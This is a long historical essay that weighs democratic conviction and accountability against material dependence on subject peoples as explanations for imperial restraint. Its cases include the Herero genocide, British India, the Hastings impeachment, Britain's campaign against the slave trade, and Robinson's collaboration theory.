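# Whether democratic values or material dependence explains the restraint of empires

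## What is being explained, and by what

An empire is a state that rules other peoples without giving them an equal share in its government. Historians call the ruling country the metropole. The peoples it rules on these terms, usually without a vote, are called subject peoples. *Civilized Barbarism* (MacDonald 2023), a study of colonial war, quotes an estimate that the colonial empires at their height, before the Second World War, covered 42 percent of the planet's area and affected 32 percent of its inhabitants.

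Several of the best-known empires of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries belonged to countries that were becoming more democratic at home. The philosopher John Stuart Mill saw no contradiction in this. He wrote in *Considerations on Representative Government* that free states could hold dependencies just as other states did, and that Britain was the greatest modern example.

The same countries relied heavily on the people they ruled. According to Macmillan's *The Evolution of British Rule*, a textbook account, the top tier of the civil service in India in 1900 had fewer than 3,500 officials, all of them white, for a population of 300 million, or about one for every 86,000 people. Indians did most of the remaining work of government.

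When an empire held back from something it had the power to do, the reason may have been democratic values and institutions in the metropole or the empire's material dependence on its subjects. Both conditions often held in the same places over the same decades, so showing that one was present is weak evidence that it caused the restraint.

The restraint of empires needs explaining. *The foundations of European Expansion and Dominion* (2010) treats imperialism as a response to unequal power. It argues that when one side is much stronger, some people on that side will try to use their strength to rule the other, and they will always find a justification. This argument explains why empires expand, but the temptation to use superior strength presumably continues after conquest.

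### Five kinds of restraint

Restraint means that an empire does less harm to a subject people, or takes less from them, than it could. The term does not imply praise. An empire that takes a third of the harvest when it could have taken half has shown restraint, even if the farmers still go hungry.

Mere weakness does not count as restraint either. A governor whose soldiers cannot march far from the coast is not restraining himself when he leaves the interior alone. This distinction is hard to apply because many colonial states were weak. According to MacDonald, the government's authority in many colonies barely reached beyond the coastal enclaves or the capital.

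Five things can fall under the heading:

- Not killing or expelling people: after a public outcry in Germany, Kaiser Wilhelm II rescinded General Lothar von Trotha's 1904 extermination order against the Herero of South West Africa, though too late for most of them.
- Not enslaving them: the British outlawed slavery in India in the nineteenth century.
- Leaving local institutions in place: after crushing the Indian uprising of 1857, Britain let the princely states continue under their own rulers.
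- Granting rights: in 1924 the United States Congress authorized certificates of citizenship for American Indians, in an act that DocsTeach's *Did the 19th amendment achieve voting rights for all?* reproduces.
- Withdrawing: Britain gave up its rule over India in 1947.

A single cause need not account for all five. An empire that is short of workers has a reason not to kill them, and the same shortage is a reason to force them to work. In the Herero case, the need for labour was used as an argument against killing. The governor, Theodor Leutwein, had called the destruction of the Herero a grave economic mistake because the colony needed them as cattle breeders and labourers. Trotha wanted the nation annihilated. In a journal entry that The Namibian reprints, written within a day of the order, he complained that the governor and some long-settled Afrikaners regarded the Herero as "necessary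 labour material".

In Berlin, Chancellor Bülow had no authority over the army and could only advise the Kaiser. According to Wikipedia's *Herero and Namaqua genocide*, he advised that Trotha's conduct was contrary to Christian and humanitarian principle, economically devastating and bad for Germany's reputation. He gave moral and material reasons together, and nobody can now say which persuaded the Kaiser.

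On new orders at the end of 1904, soldiers herded the prisoners into concentration camps and gave them to private companies as slave labourers. *Lothar von Trotha's Extermination Order (October 2, 1904)* cites an estimate that the campaign killed 80 percent of the Herero, and many more died in the camps. The change from extermination to forced labour looks more like the work of people who wanted labourers than of people who had accepted Bülow's humanitarian principle.

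Dependence explains why the British kept the Indian princes better than liberal conviction does. The British ruled with the cooperation of princely allies whom, as Macmillan puts it, they "could not afford to offend". A believer in equal rights, by contrast, has some reason to depose a prince who denies them to his own people. The ban on slavery in India was only partly a limit that the British set on themselves. Many of the slaveholders were Indian, so the ban was also an intervention in local society.

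An empire that needs a people's work has a reason to stay, so dependence can explain its withdrawal only if it no longer needs that work or the people have stopped cooperating.

### Conviction and sanction

The democratic explanation makes two separate claims. The first is that conviction restrains officials. Liberal norms are beliefs about rights and legitimate rule that make some ways of treating subjects seem wrong, whatever the empire gains. An official who holds these beliefs will refuse to burn a village even if nobody at home would ever hear of it.

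The other claim attributes restraint to metropolitan accountability, the power of voters, parliament, courts and press in the metropole to expose and punish what officials do abroad. This power can restrain even an official who has no scruples, provided he expects someone to find out.

Secrecy is therefore a useful clue. MacDonald reports that colonial officials called massacres "battles" and wrote that prisoners they had executed had died trying to escape. They chose these words for readers at home, who one French official thought would get "upset a little too quickly". The officials must have thought that these readers could hurt them, which is some evidence that accountability had force. It is also evidence that they knew how to get around it, and it suggests that they did not share their readers' convictions.

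Norms restrain people only when those people think the norms apply. Colonial powers often regarded their opponents as savages and so denied them the protection of the usual limits on war. Professed norms are also a poor guide to practice. Between the world wars, British military writers set out a doctrine of "minimum force", but the army in the field kept relying on exemplary violence.

Even a sincere liberal could limit his principles to suit the empire's interest. Mill wrote that the military purpose came first in small posts such as Gibraltar and Aden. He held that the inhabitants could have no part in governing, though they should have every liberty compatible with that restriction.

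### Labour, taxes, soldiers and administrators

Material dependence is an empire's need for its subjects' labour, taxes, military service or administrative work. These needs protect different people, and to different degrees. An empire that needs labour has reason to keep a population alive and nearby, but overseers can compel work, and one labourer can usually replace another. A government that depends on taxes has to leave farmers enough to plant the next crop.

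Soldiers have more leverage because they are armed. The rising of 1857 began among the sepoys, the Indian soldiers in British service. Their grievances included high taxes and cartridges greased with cow and pig fat, which offended Hindus and Muslims. The revolt spread quickly through northern and central India before the British crushed it.

Administrators have a different kind of leverage, because a chief or a tax official is useful for his knowledge and his authority among his own people, both of which are hard to obtain by force. This is probably the strongest form of dependence, but the fewest people can exploit it, and a prince's bargaining power may do nothing for the peasants who pay his taxes.

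### How a colony was governed

The metropole appointed a governor or high commissioner, who came with a small staff. These officials bargained with kings, paramount chiefs and other local authorities over who would govern what. An intermediary was a local person or institution that governed, policed or taxed for the empire. Intermediaries also administered justice, allocated land and recruited forced labour. The historian Ronald Robinson, who built a theory of empire on this arrangement, called such people "collaborators". The word implies no treason here, although Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues point out in *Cooperation and Empire* that German and French readers can hardly hear it without thinking of the Nazi occupation.

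India shows how few officials there were. The Indian Civil Service, which supplied the senior administrators, never had more than twelve hundred members, according to Ewing's *Administering India*. (The textbook's larger figure for 1900 presumably includes other senior posts.) Most ICS members were district officers, and LSU Libraries' *People at home thought it was all play and no work* describes them as virtual rulers of several hundred districts, each with perhaps a few other Europeans and a body of Indian officials and clerks.

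Early in an empire's expansion the local side could set terms. When British diplomats came to the court of the Nizam of Hyderabad in the late eighteenth century, they had to follow Indo-Persian diplomatic custom, and the Nizam demanded troops he could use against his Indian rivals in return for his cooperation.

Colonial states that bargained also used force. Bührer and colleagues note that when cooperation failed, the colonial state usually tried to enforce it violently, and that the same government could work politely with one class of its subjects while exploiting another. Officials also liked to collect testimonials of consent to show the government at home, and they frequently coerced people into giving them. A chief's mark on a treaty is therefore weak evidence that he had a choice.

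Imperial governments relied on intermediaries to varying degrees. Under indirect rule, they worked mainly through existing local rulers and courts. Under direct rule, they replaced these with their own bureaucracy, which cost more and took time to build. They still needed local clerks, translators and soldiers.

In a settler colony, many people from the ruling country lived permanently and often competed with the inhabitants for land. Emmanuel, in *White Settler Colonialism and the Myth of Investment Imperialism*, faulted the usual theories of empire for overlooking these colonists as a third party, distinct from the ruling country and the people it exploited. Settlers matter here because they could fill a militia and run an economy, which could make the empire less dependent on its subjects. They also tended to want more from the inhabitants than the governor did, above all their land.

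### How democratic the metropoles were

Democracy is a matter of degree, and for much of the period the degree was low. Spychal (2026), in *How many people could vote in the UK after the 1832 Reform Act?*, says that the British electoral system between 1832 and 1868 was not a democracy. No woman could vote in a parliamentary election, and at the 1847 election at most 16.6 percent of adult men were on the register. The figure was 20.8 percent in England and 7.5 percent in Ireland, and in County Mayo it was one man in fifty.

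Parliament then widened the franchise in steps. The 1867 reform raised the electorate of England and Wales from about one million men to two million, and after 1884 about 60 percent of men could vote, according to UK Parliament's *The Great Reform Act 1832*. The secret ballot came in 1872. An act of 1918 gave the vote to all men over 21 and to women over 30 who met a property test. Women got the vote on the same terms as men only in 1928, when about five million of them joined the electoral roll, according to the University of Reading's *The Representation of the People Act 1928*.

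France extended the vote to men faster and to women more slowly. According to the Archives de Vaucluse, a decree of 5 March 1848 restored universal male suffrage and an ordinance of 21 April 1944 extended the vote to women. A wide franchise did not guarantee accountable government, since Napoleon III kept male suffrage but ruled largely as he liked until 1870.

In the United States, most white men could vote by the middle of the nineteenth century. The Fifteenth Amendment banned denying the vote because of race in 1870, and the Nineteenth banned denying it because of sex in 1920. But many Southern states kept discriminating against Black voters, and DocsTeach's *Fifteenth Amendment* credits the Voting Rights Act of 1965 with abolishing the remaining barriers.

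These dates limit what voters can explain. A British governor who held back in 1850 had little reason to fear the mass of the population at home. He might still have feared Parliament or the newspapers, and propertied men could hold humanitarian convictions whether or not anyone else could vote.

Colonial subjects usually had no vote in the metropole at any of these dates. In 1848, the year French men gained the vote, the new constitution made Algeria French territory. Yet its Muslim and Jewish inhabitants were French without enjoying civil or political rights, according to the historian Patrick Weil, quoted in *Les Algériens et le droit de vote pendant la colonisation* (2023). The 1944 ordinance also left out the women whom French law classed as colonial "indigènes", according to INA's *Le vote des femmes (1944)* (2021).

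Britain gave self-government to white-settler colonies such as Canada and Australia, and by 1885 the newly founded Indian National Congress was asking why India should not have it too, as Macmillan's *The British and the Indian Educated Elite* relates. Accountability in colonies without self-government was therefore mostly indirect. An Indian or Algerian with a grievance had to find a voter, an editor or a member of parliament in Europe to take it up.

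### Why the cause matters

Restraint was the exception in colonial wars. MacDonald finds that 76 percent of states in these wars adopted civilian victimization, a strategy of deliberately killing noncombatants or trying to, compared with 31 percent in wars between states. Neither democracy nor dependence can have reliably protected noncombatants, and a good explanation has to account for the many failures of restraint as well as the cases in which states held back.

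Which cause protects a subject people matters little to them until one of the causes disappears. If conviction and accountability explain the restraint, a people that the metropole no longer needs can expect much the same treatment as before, and should worry instead about a coup or press censorship in the ruling country. If dependence explains it, the danger comes when settlers, imported labourers or machines can replace the subjects, and elections in the metropole will not avert it. The effect of one cause may also depend on the presence of the other. A strike by colonial workers, for instance, might win concessions only where the government has to answer to a parliament for breaking it by force. In that case, the loss of either cause could be enough to end the restraint.

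## The case that democratic values and accountability restrained empires

People who credit democracy with restraining empires usually start from free speech. If the press and parliament are free, someone will report what officials do abroad, and the officials' allies will have to defend it to a public that has beliefs about rights, which is very hard to do for some practices. If the government carries on regardless, citizens can organise, petition and vote it out. The boldest version of the claim is that argument and organisation together can defeat economic interest, so that an empire gives up something profitable because enough people at home think it wrong.

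That version is the one worth testing. When restraint costs an empire nothing, almost any motive will explain it.

### Burke and answerable rule

The idea that the rulers of a distant people must answer for their conduct is older than mass voting. Its best-known British advocate was Edmund Burke, a member of parliament who spent years trying to punish Warren Hastings, governor-general of Bengal until 1785. Hastings governed for the East India Company, a trading corporation that had come to rule millions of Indians. In a 1783 speech on a bill to reform the Company, Burke argued that those with political power over other people hold it in trust, and must use it for those people's benefit and answer to somebody for how they use it. Because Parliament had given the Company its powers, he argued, the Company had to answer to Parliament.

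The House of Commons impeached Hastings in 1787, and his trial before the House of Lords opened the next year. The charges included extorting money from the raja of Benares and from the mother and grandmother of the ruler of Awadh. Hastings argued in part that Indian rulers had always held arbitrary power and that he had governed as they did. Burke called this "geographical morality", the belief that a man's duties depend on where he is. He argued that the Company could not have given Hastings arbitrary power because nobody had such power to give.

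The Lords acquitted Hastings on every charge in 1795, and the Indians whose money he had taken got nothing from the verdict. It is plausible that the seven-year trial was itself a punishment and that later governors knew it, but this is hard to show, and Parliament never impeached another governor-general. Burke was also not a democrat. He saw British power in India as a trust, which gave Indians a claim to good government but no say in choosing it.

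### How an argument changes a practice

The political scientist Neta Crawford built a modern theory on the same intuition. Her *Argument and Change in World Politics* (2002) covers about five hundred years of dispute over colonialism, from the Spanish conquest of the Americas to southern Africa in the twentieth century. She wanted to explain how slavery, forced labour and finally colonial rule went from normal to embarrassing for governments to defend.

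On her account, people rarely feel a need to justify a practice that everybody takes for granted. Critics first have to make it look strange, so that its defenders have to give reasons for it. The critics can then show that these reasons conflict with something the audience already believes, such as that all human beings have souls. If they persuade enough people, the practice loses its legitimacy and the burden of proof moves to those who want to keep it. The critics must also offer an alternative. The change lasts when governments write it into laws and treaties and set up offices to enforce them.

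This process can restrain even an official who cares nothing for Africans, because he still has to give his reasons in public and fewer reasons remain acceptable. The trouble with the theory is that arguments and interests often change together. A practice that is no longer profitable is also easier to condemn, so a moral argument may win because accepting it no longer means giving up much profit. Separating the two explanations requires a case in which the moral argument and the financial interest conflicted.

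### The slave trade as a test

Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade comes closest to showing that democratic values restrained an empire. Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, call it the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to free the slaves in Britain's own colonies. British governments also bribed, pressured and sometimes attacked other countries to make them stop importing slaves, until Cuba, the last large importer, gave way in 1867.

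Britain had a lot to lose by ending the slave trade. Its ships carried 52 percent of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805, and its colonies grew 55 percent of the world's sugar. West Indian sugar production was worth about 4 percent of Great Britain's national income. The planters depended on imported slaves for labour, so material dependence was a reason to continue the trade and cannot explain why Parliament stopped it.

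Kaufmann and Pape define a "costly international moral action" strictly. Its advocates must justify it openly on moral grounds. It must, on balance, harm the acting country's citizens in wealth, lives or security, and many or most of them must realise this at least vaguely. The main political groups, above all the policy's strongest supporters, must also bear part of the harm, since a group that made everyone else bear it would have hijacked the state. Foreign aid qualifies if the donor has little expectation of getting business in return, but the American liberation of occupied countries in the Second World War does not, because the United States had security interests at stake.

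There is good evidence that Britons knew antislavery policy was expensive. In Sheffield, 769 cutlers petitioned against the slave trade in 1789, although they expected to lose exports to Africa. In 1833, compensating slave owners was projected to raise taxes by 4 percent for ten years. Duties that protected British colonial sugar against slave-grown foreign sugar cost consumers at least £5 million a year from 1835 to 1846.

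Kaufmann and Pape estimate that about 5,000 Britons died in the campaign against the slave trade, including soldiers in the West African garrisons and civilian officials as well as sailors. Counts of naval deaths alone are lower. Defense.info's *When a Navy Draws Moral Lines at Sea* (2026) gives almost 1,600 between 1830 and 1865, and Sullivan, in *Britain's War Against the Slave Trade*, gives around 2,000 for the whole campaign. Disease killed most of them. The Independent reports that a quarter of the squadron's men died in 1829, mainly of yellow fever.

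The campaign also damaged Britain's relations with other countries. Britain had a war scare with the United States in 1841 and fought a short undeclared war against Brazil in 1850. French anger at British searches of French ships helped spoil an alliance, and Kaufmann and Pape think this pushed Britain closer to Russia than it wanted to be.

### What the 1.78 percent consists of

Kaufmann and Pape estimate the economic cost at 1.78 percent of national income a year, averaged over the sixty years from 1808 to 1867.

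| Source of loss | Percent of national income a year | Kind of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Naval, legal and diplomatic effort | 0.05 | Government spending |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09 | Government spending |
| Customs revenue | 0.08 | Estimated lost revenue |
| Slave trade, with supplies to slave traders | 0.55 | Estimated lost trade |
| Exports to West Africa | 0.17 | Estimated lost trade |
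| Exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 | Estimated lost trade |
| Carrying sugar | 0.23 | Estimated lost trade |
| Dearer sugar for British consumers | 0.24 | Estimated extra cost |
| Total as printed | 1.78 | |

The lines add up to 1.95, which is 0.17 more than the stated total. The West Africa line is also 0.17, so perhaps Kaufmann and Pape left it out because it overlaps with supplies to slave traders. They don't explain the discrepancy.

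Only the first two lines are government spending. Together they come to 0.14 percent, about 8 percent of the printed total, and the naval, legal and diplomatic work alone comes to less than 3 percent of that total. The compensation line looks small because it spreads £20 million over sixty years. That sum was about 5 percent of GDP in the year of the act, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025). Lost trade accounts for most of the rest, and its size depends on what British merchants and planters would have earned if Parliament had left slavery alone.

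The claim that the campaign was the most expensive of its kind depends on those estimates. Kaufmann and Pape compare it with foreign aid that the recipient need not spend in the donor country, which averaged 0.23 percent of rich countries' GNP between 1975 and 1996. Britain's direct spending against slavery was a smaller share of its GNP.

The historian Alan Lester has criticised campaigners for a naval memorial who claimed that the West Africa Squadron, the force that hunted slave ships, alone cost 2 percent of GDP. Lester points out that the squadron's whole cost falls within the smallest item in the table. The figure for that item may be too low, but the patrols were a modest expense even by Sullivan's estimate of almost £40 million, or about £670,000 a year. British national income in the early 1830s was around £355 million, going by Kaufmann and Pape's figures for the national debt,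 so the squadron would have cost just under 0.2 percent of it. The average share would be lower, because national income later grew.

Lost trade still counts as a cost of restraint, since most of that cost will be gains the empire passed up. Those gains are hard to measure, and Kaufmann and Pape's article gives percentages without showing how they were calculated. A merchant who gave up slaving could put his ship into another trade, and the country then lost only the difference in profit. If the estimates count all the lost business as loss, they are too high. According to the campaigning site History Reclaimed, David Eltis, a leading historian of the slave trade, argued in a 2025 book that slavery had only a limited effect on the British economy. If he is right, giving it up presumably did limited damage to the whole economy too. Britain bore a real cost, but the estimate of 1.78 percent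 is uncertain.

### Was slavery already failing?

In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that Britain gave up nothing of value when it abolished the slave trade and then slavery, because the sugar islands were in decline and ending both served British capitalism. If he was right, Parliament took moral credit for ending a system that was already failing economically.

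Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977), his word for deliberately killing a thriving economic system. Just when Parliament abolished the slave trade, in the years 1803–07, Britain was doing 21 percent of its foreign trade with its West Indian colonies, a larger share than at any other time. The slave trade was busy too, with around 1,340 voyages from British ports carrying nearly 400,000 Africans between 1791 and 1800, according to Royal Museums Greenwich. Investors normally earned a steady return of slightly under 10 percent, according to *Beyond and against capitalism* (Stamatov 2014).

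British West Indian sugar declined after Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807. Over the next thirty-five years, the islands' production fell by nearly a quarter, while production in the competing slave economies more than tripled. By 1850 Britain's share of world sugar had dropped from 55 percent to 15. Williams therefore has a better case for the abolition of slavery in 1833 than for the abolition of the trade in 1807, but much of the islands' decline by 1833 came from Parliament cutting off their supply of slaves. Kaufmann and Pape describe his thesis as discredited. Rönnbäck, Daudin and colleagues (2026), in *Benefitting from brutality*, still call the profits of the slave trade one of the most contentious issues in the field.

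Later historians looked for a subtler link between capitalism and abolition. David Brion Davis suggested that opposing slavery suited an ideology that was comfortable with wage labour. Stamatov objects that French merchants and Catalan industrialists had the same economic interests as their British counterparts but sided with slavery. Thomas Haskell thought that long-distance trade taught people to trace the remote consequences of their actions, and so to feel responsible for distant suffering. Stamatov replies that British slave traders should then have been the first to feel this way, since they ran some of the most complicated businesses of their day in a nearly free market, yet none of them joined the abolitionists.

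These objections don't rule out another material motive, the fear of slave revolts. After a rising in Jamaica in 1831, militias led by the planters killed hundreds of black people. In 1832 Thomas Buxton, the abolitionists' leader in the Commons, warned that the colonies would face civil war unless Parliament ended slavery. This fear may well have moved some votes in 1833, but it does much less to explain why Britain kept chasing Spanish and Brazilian slave ships for another thirty years.

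### What the patrols achieved

The campaign's results were poor for a long time. From 1811 to 1850, slavers shipped an average of 525,000 people across the Atlantic each decade, while the navy freed about 150,000 in the campaign's entire sixty years. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* (2012) cites an estimate that the patrols stopped only about 10 percent of the traffic.

Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan re-examined the patrols using new archival data in *The Long Campaign* (2025). According to Marginal Revolution's summary, they found that the patrols took up over 14 percent of the fleet at their peak around 1850 and reduced the slave trade only modestly. The big fall came when Brazil, the largest remaining market, passed its own law against the trade in 1850. Eltis similarly found that the squadron did little before 1850, and that it shrank when the navy needed ships for the Opium War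 and the Crimean War.

Kaufmann and Pape rate the British effort much higher, crediting it with ending about 80 percent of the slave trade, but they include the coercion of Brazil and Cuba. In June 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships, and Brazil gave way that September. Brazil had already outlawed the trade in 1831, to no effect. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* attributes the different outcome in 1850 largely to changes inside Brazil, where the state had grown stronger and the elite's calculations had changed. British coercion and these domestic changes were probably both necessary.

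The years when the patrols were failing are useful evidence of motive. A government that wanted profit or naval advantage had every reason to give up. Some members of parliament wanted it to, but in 1850 the Commons voted down a motion to withdraw the squadron. Gwee and Tan studied the votes on ending the patrols and found that ideology, meaning principled opposition to the slave trade, was the main reason members supported keeping them. National prestige and the habits of the Foreign Office, which had had a Slave Trade Department since 1821, probably also helped keep the patrols going.

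Accountability also worked in ways the abolitionists did not want. In the *Le Louis* case of 1817, a British judge ruled that the navy had no right to search foreign ships in peacetime without a treaty. When Palmerston, the foreign secretary, ordered the seizure of Portuguese slavers in the late 1830s, he had to ask Parliament to protect the officers from being sued. British courts could clearly restrain British officers far from home, though in these cases the restraint protected slave traders.

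Antislavery principles did not always limit the empire's size, either. Under pressure from missionaries, Britain intervened in Lagos in 1851 to install a more cooperative ruler, and it annexed Lagos in 1861.

### Who the abolitionists were

The case so far supports the claim that conviction can override material interest, but Kaufmann and Pape add a large qualification about whose conviction it was. By the middle of the eighteenth century most Britons already thought slavery was wrong because it violated every man's right to liberty, but almost nobody tried to do anything about it before the early 1780s.

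Those who finally acted against slavery were mostly Protestant Dissenters, who worshipped outside the established Church of England. They included Quakers, Baptists and, increasingly, Methodists. The law barred them from universities and various offices and made them pay tithes to a church they did not belong to. They saw the planters, the aristocracy and the Anglican bishops as a single corrupt power. West Indian planters persecuted their missionaries, and the Church of England itself owned two slave plantations on Barbados. Many also believed that God punishes nations. They read the loss of the American colonies in 1783 as a warning and saw ending slavery as part of a programme to save England.

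The abolitionists knew little about African cultures and had little respect for them, and they hoped to turn freed slaves into pious Christians and docile workers. Kaufmann and Pape conclude that concern for foreigners is almost never enough by itself to make a society accept large sacrifices.

The distinction between religious and liberal motives for opposing slavery may be too sharp. The Dissenters condemned slavery because they believed that all human beings, including Africans, could reason and therefore be saved. In 1774 John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, called slave-holding contrary to natural justice. Many of the same people also campaigned for a wider franchise and for the rights of Catholics. They may have felt little for Africans, but their hatred of arbitrary power was a liberal value by most definitions, and they applied it abroad as well as at home.

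### How they won

Before 1806 the abolitionists could count on about thirty members of the Commons, too few to win a majority by conviction alone. They succeeded through what Kaufmann and Pape call a "saintly logroll". In ordinary logrolling, politicians trade votes for each other's favourite causes. The "Saints", as opponents called the abolitionists, had nothing to trade, because they would not compromise on slavery and agreed on little else. A party that wanted to be associated with their popular cause had to adopt it.

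In 1807 both sides of British politics had a reason to abolish the slave trade. The conservative Tories had spent the war with France suppressing reformers, and needed to show that they listened to the public. Abolition was a safe concession because its effects fell overseas and it left the electoral system alone. For the more reform-minded Whigs, it was the most they could get. Public pressure was real even though few people could vote. About 390,000 people had signed petitions against the trade in 1791–92, and politicians noticed that this was more than the number who had elected Parliament.

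The Reform Act of 1832 let the Dissenters vote as well as sign petitions. They became about 21 percent of the electorate, and the two main parties were often closely matched. Antislavery societies published lists of candidates who had pledged to support emancipation, and voters elected between 140 and 200 of them. In 1833 Parliament received petitions with nearly 1.5 million signatures, almost twice the number of voters. In 1841 a Whig government proposed to cut the duties on foreign sugar, much of it slave-grown. Thirty-three of its own members deserted over the issue, and the government fell.

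This is an example of metropolitan accountability working as its defenders describe, but universal suffrage played no part in it. The three largest Dissenting sects made up about 6 percent of the adult population, and the narrow franchise, which favoured the urban middle class, gave Dissenters far more weight than universal suffrage would have. A wider electorate might also have cared more about the price of sugar. In 1846, the one time that opponents mobilised the public on a large scale, Parliament equalised the sugar duties. Sugar production in Cuba and Brazil rose sharply, and by the late 1840s slave exports from West Africa had climbed to more than 78,000 people a year.

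### Who got the money

The emancipation act of 1833 paid £20 million to the slave owners and nothing to the slaves. It also bound the slaves to go on working for their owners as "apprentices" for five to seven years. Most abolitionists opposed the payment because they believed nobody could own a person. The payment passed because Parliament was still full of upper-class men who would not set a precedent against private property. New petitions and public meetings forced the government to end apprenticeship early, in 1838.

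Marginal Revolution defends compensating the slave owners as the only practical and peaceful way to free more than 800,000 people, and as proof that taxpayers would pay to right a wrong. Both may be true, but the act also shows that the liberal values of 1833 included property rights, and that MPs met the owners' claim in cash while making the slaves wait for their freedom.

The history of abolition in France fits the democratic explanation well. Revolutionary France abolished slavery in the 1790s, Napoleon restored it in 1802, and the republic that gave all Frenchmen the vote in 1848 abolished it again. The United States does not fit, because white men had a wide franchise there, yet it took a civil war to end slavery. American slaveholders were voters with great power in national politics, and the southern churches backed them. The British planters' interest, by contrast, could rely on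 no more than nineteen members of the Commons in 1833. Voters in Britain were able to support freeing the slaves partly because so few of them owned any.

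## The case that need for local people restrained empires

Few acts of imperial restraint followed a petition like Sheffield's. More often, a governor left a local court alone or set a tax lower than he might have, and hardly anybody in Europe noticed. Ronald Robinson's 1972 theory of collaboration explains many of these quieter cases, although restraint was not his subject. He wanted to know how a handful of European officials had managed the societies of Africa and Asia, and how fairly small nationalist movements had later persuaded them to leave. He argued that in both cases the officials depended on local people willing to work with them.

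### Robinson's bargain

The theory starts from the wish to run an empire cheaply. Robinson and John Gallagher had argued in 1953 that British governments preferred to get what they wanted abroad through influence, and paid to rule only when influence failed. Attard (2022), in *Informal Empire*, calls a bargain with local partners fundamental to that argument. Robinson's later essay argued that the same bargain was central to colonial rule. European taxpayers would not pay for large garrisons and bureaucracies overseas, so officials had to get local people who already had authority to keep order and supply revenue and men.

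Those people wanted something in return, and an empire could offer trade, arms, salaries, titles and protection from rivals. According to the textbook *Ways of the World with Sources*, Indian princes, Muslim emirs and African rulers often kept much of their earlier status and many of their privileges, while humbler men found employment and security in colonial armies. Local partners mattered from the moment of conquest. Bührer and colleagues point out that the tiny Spanish forces in the Americas could never have beaten the Aztecs and the Incas without allies among those empires' local rivals. According to the Historical Association's *The New Imperialism*, Robinson similarly argued that Europeans would have found it difficult or impossible to conquer Africa without African collaborators.

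An intermediary was useful to an empire only while his own people obeyed him, and a chief who collected a ruinous tax weakened his own authority. Officials therefore had to keep their demands to what he could impose on his people, and leave him enough to reward his followers. Their choice of partners also limited their policies. A government that relied on landlords could not easily redistribute land, and one that relied on Muslim emirs had a reason to restrict Christian missionaries.

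Every such bargain excluded some people, including the partners' rivals and many of the educated young. Nationalist leaders could organise these people and also win over the partners themselves. Once officials could find nobody influential to work with on tolerable terms, they had to pay for much more force or leave. Robinson thought that they then left, willingly or not.

So one mechanism explains how empires began and lasted and why they ended. That breadth is attractive, but it makes the theory hard to test, because every empire had some local people who cooperated with it. Bührer and colleagues concede that the thesis may to some extent have been a truism. It becomes informative only when historians specify which people an empire needed and how badly.

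### How much help the British needed

In 1900 the Indian Civil Service had twelve hundred members, about one for every 250,000 people. Colonies were generally thinly staffed, mainly because money was short. In *The Late Colonial State Revisited*, Darwin (2025) describes the typical colonial government as "shallow", because its narrow tax base could not support a large administration and European officials cost far more than local ones.

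The senior British officer in an Indian district often had the title of collector, but Indian subordinates, village headmen and village accountants did most of the work of assessing and gathering the land tax. In Bengal the British relied on landholders called zamindars, who had collected revenue under earlier rulers. British officials suspected them of cheating the government and oppressing the peasants. Yet the reformers of the 1790s kept them and, as Bührer and colleagues relate, tried to remake them as landlords on the model of the English gentry.

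The army depended on Indians just as heavily. Just before the 1857 rising, it had about five Indian soldiers for every European. In the twentieth century India's army was almost as big as Britain's, according to Darwin, and the Indian government lent it out for imperial purposes elsewhere.

Britain also relied on Africans to conquer and govern Nigeria. It took the northern emirate of Kano in 1903 with some 700 African soldiers and about forty Europeans. Afterwards the northern emirs and their district and village heads collected the taxes and kept a share for their own treasuries. Anthony Kirk-Greene, a historian who had served in Nigeria as a colonial official, found that in the late 1930s it had fewer than 400 administrative officers for about 20 million people, or roughly one for every 50,000.

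The emirates were convenient because they already had officials who knew how to tax. Most of sub-Saharan Africa had almost no state bureaucracy for Europeans to take over. The historian Ralph Austen writes in the volume edited by Bührer and colleagues that colonial governments there usually had to impose rural tax collection for the first time. In south-eastern Nigeria, where many communities had no single ruler, the British appointed "warrant chiefs", named for the government certificates that gave them authority.

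These figures show that the British needed a great many local people. But any one of them may have been easy to replace, which would have left that person with little to bargain with.

### What a ruler would concede

Suppose a ruler cares only about gain. Let V be the value to him of one local person's cooperation, r the cost of replacing that person with someone who would do the same work, and k the cost of forcing that person to do it, including guards, careless work and the risk of revolt. The ruler will concede at most the smallest of the three. He would lose money if he conceded more than V, do better to hire someone else if he had to concede more than r, and do better to use force if he had to concede more than k.

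The values below are invented.

| Situation | V | r | k | Most the ruler will concede |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chief whom few others could replace | 100 | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| The same chief, with a willing rival | 100 | 10 | 60 | 10 |
| A whole army refusing together | 100 | 150 | 130 | 100 |

The chief's work is worth the same in the second case as in the first, but he has lost almost all his bargaining power. The last case shows that soldiers have more bargaining power as a group, because a government can replace one of them cheaply but may be unable to replace all of them at a price it is willing to pay.

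The last column gives the upper limit on the concession, which may be higher than the concession actually made. Suppose that a chief who cooperates loses standing among his people worth 20 to him. If the ceiling is 60, any concession between 20 and 60 leaves both sides better off, and where they settle depends on skill or patience. No deal can benefit both sides if the ceiling is 10, so the rival gets the job.

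The model also refines Robinson's account of how empires end. A shortage of willing partners is not enough, because a ruler with V at 100 and k at 60 can compel the work and still gain 40. He leaves when replacing the people he needs, forcing them, and meeting their demands would each cost more than their cooperation is worth. This can happen because r and k have risen or because V has fallen, so a withdrawal may show that the subjects had become strong, or only that what they supplied had become less valuable to the empire.

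Two of the model's assumptions matter here. The first is that workers can withhold effort, which makes compulsion difficult. This is truer of an interpreter, whose employer cannot check the translation, than of a labourer whom an overseer can watch all day, and colonial governments did compel a great deal of labour. The second is that the ruler wants only gain. An official with scruples would concede more, and a parliament that punished atrocities would raise k even for an official without scruples. Some of the restraint that seems to come from dependence may therefore come from accountability.

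Rulers could also reduce their dependence on any one local group. Xypolia, a political scientist, argues that Britain deliberately built structures of "divide and rule" to profit from hostility between local communities. She draws on the sociologist Georg Simmel's idea of a third party who gains from two others' quarrel. Where communities fear each other, each can serve as a cheap replacement for the other. Even without such a policy, replacement soldiers were often easy to find. Bührer and colleagues note that many regions had military traditions and plenty of men ready to serve the highest bidder.

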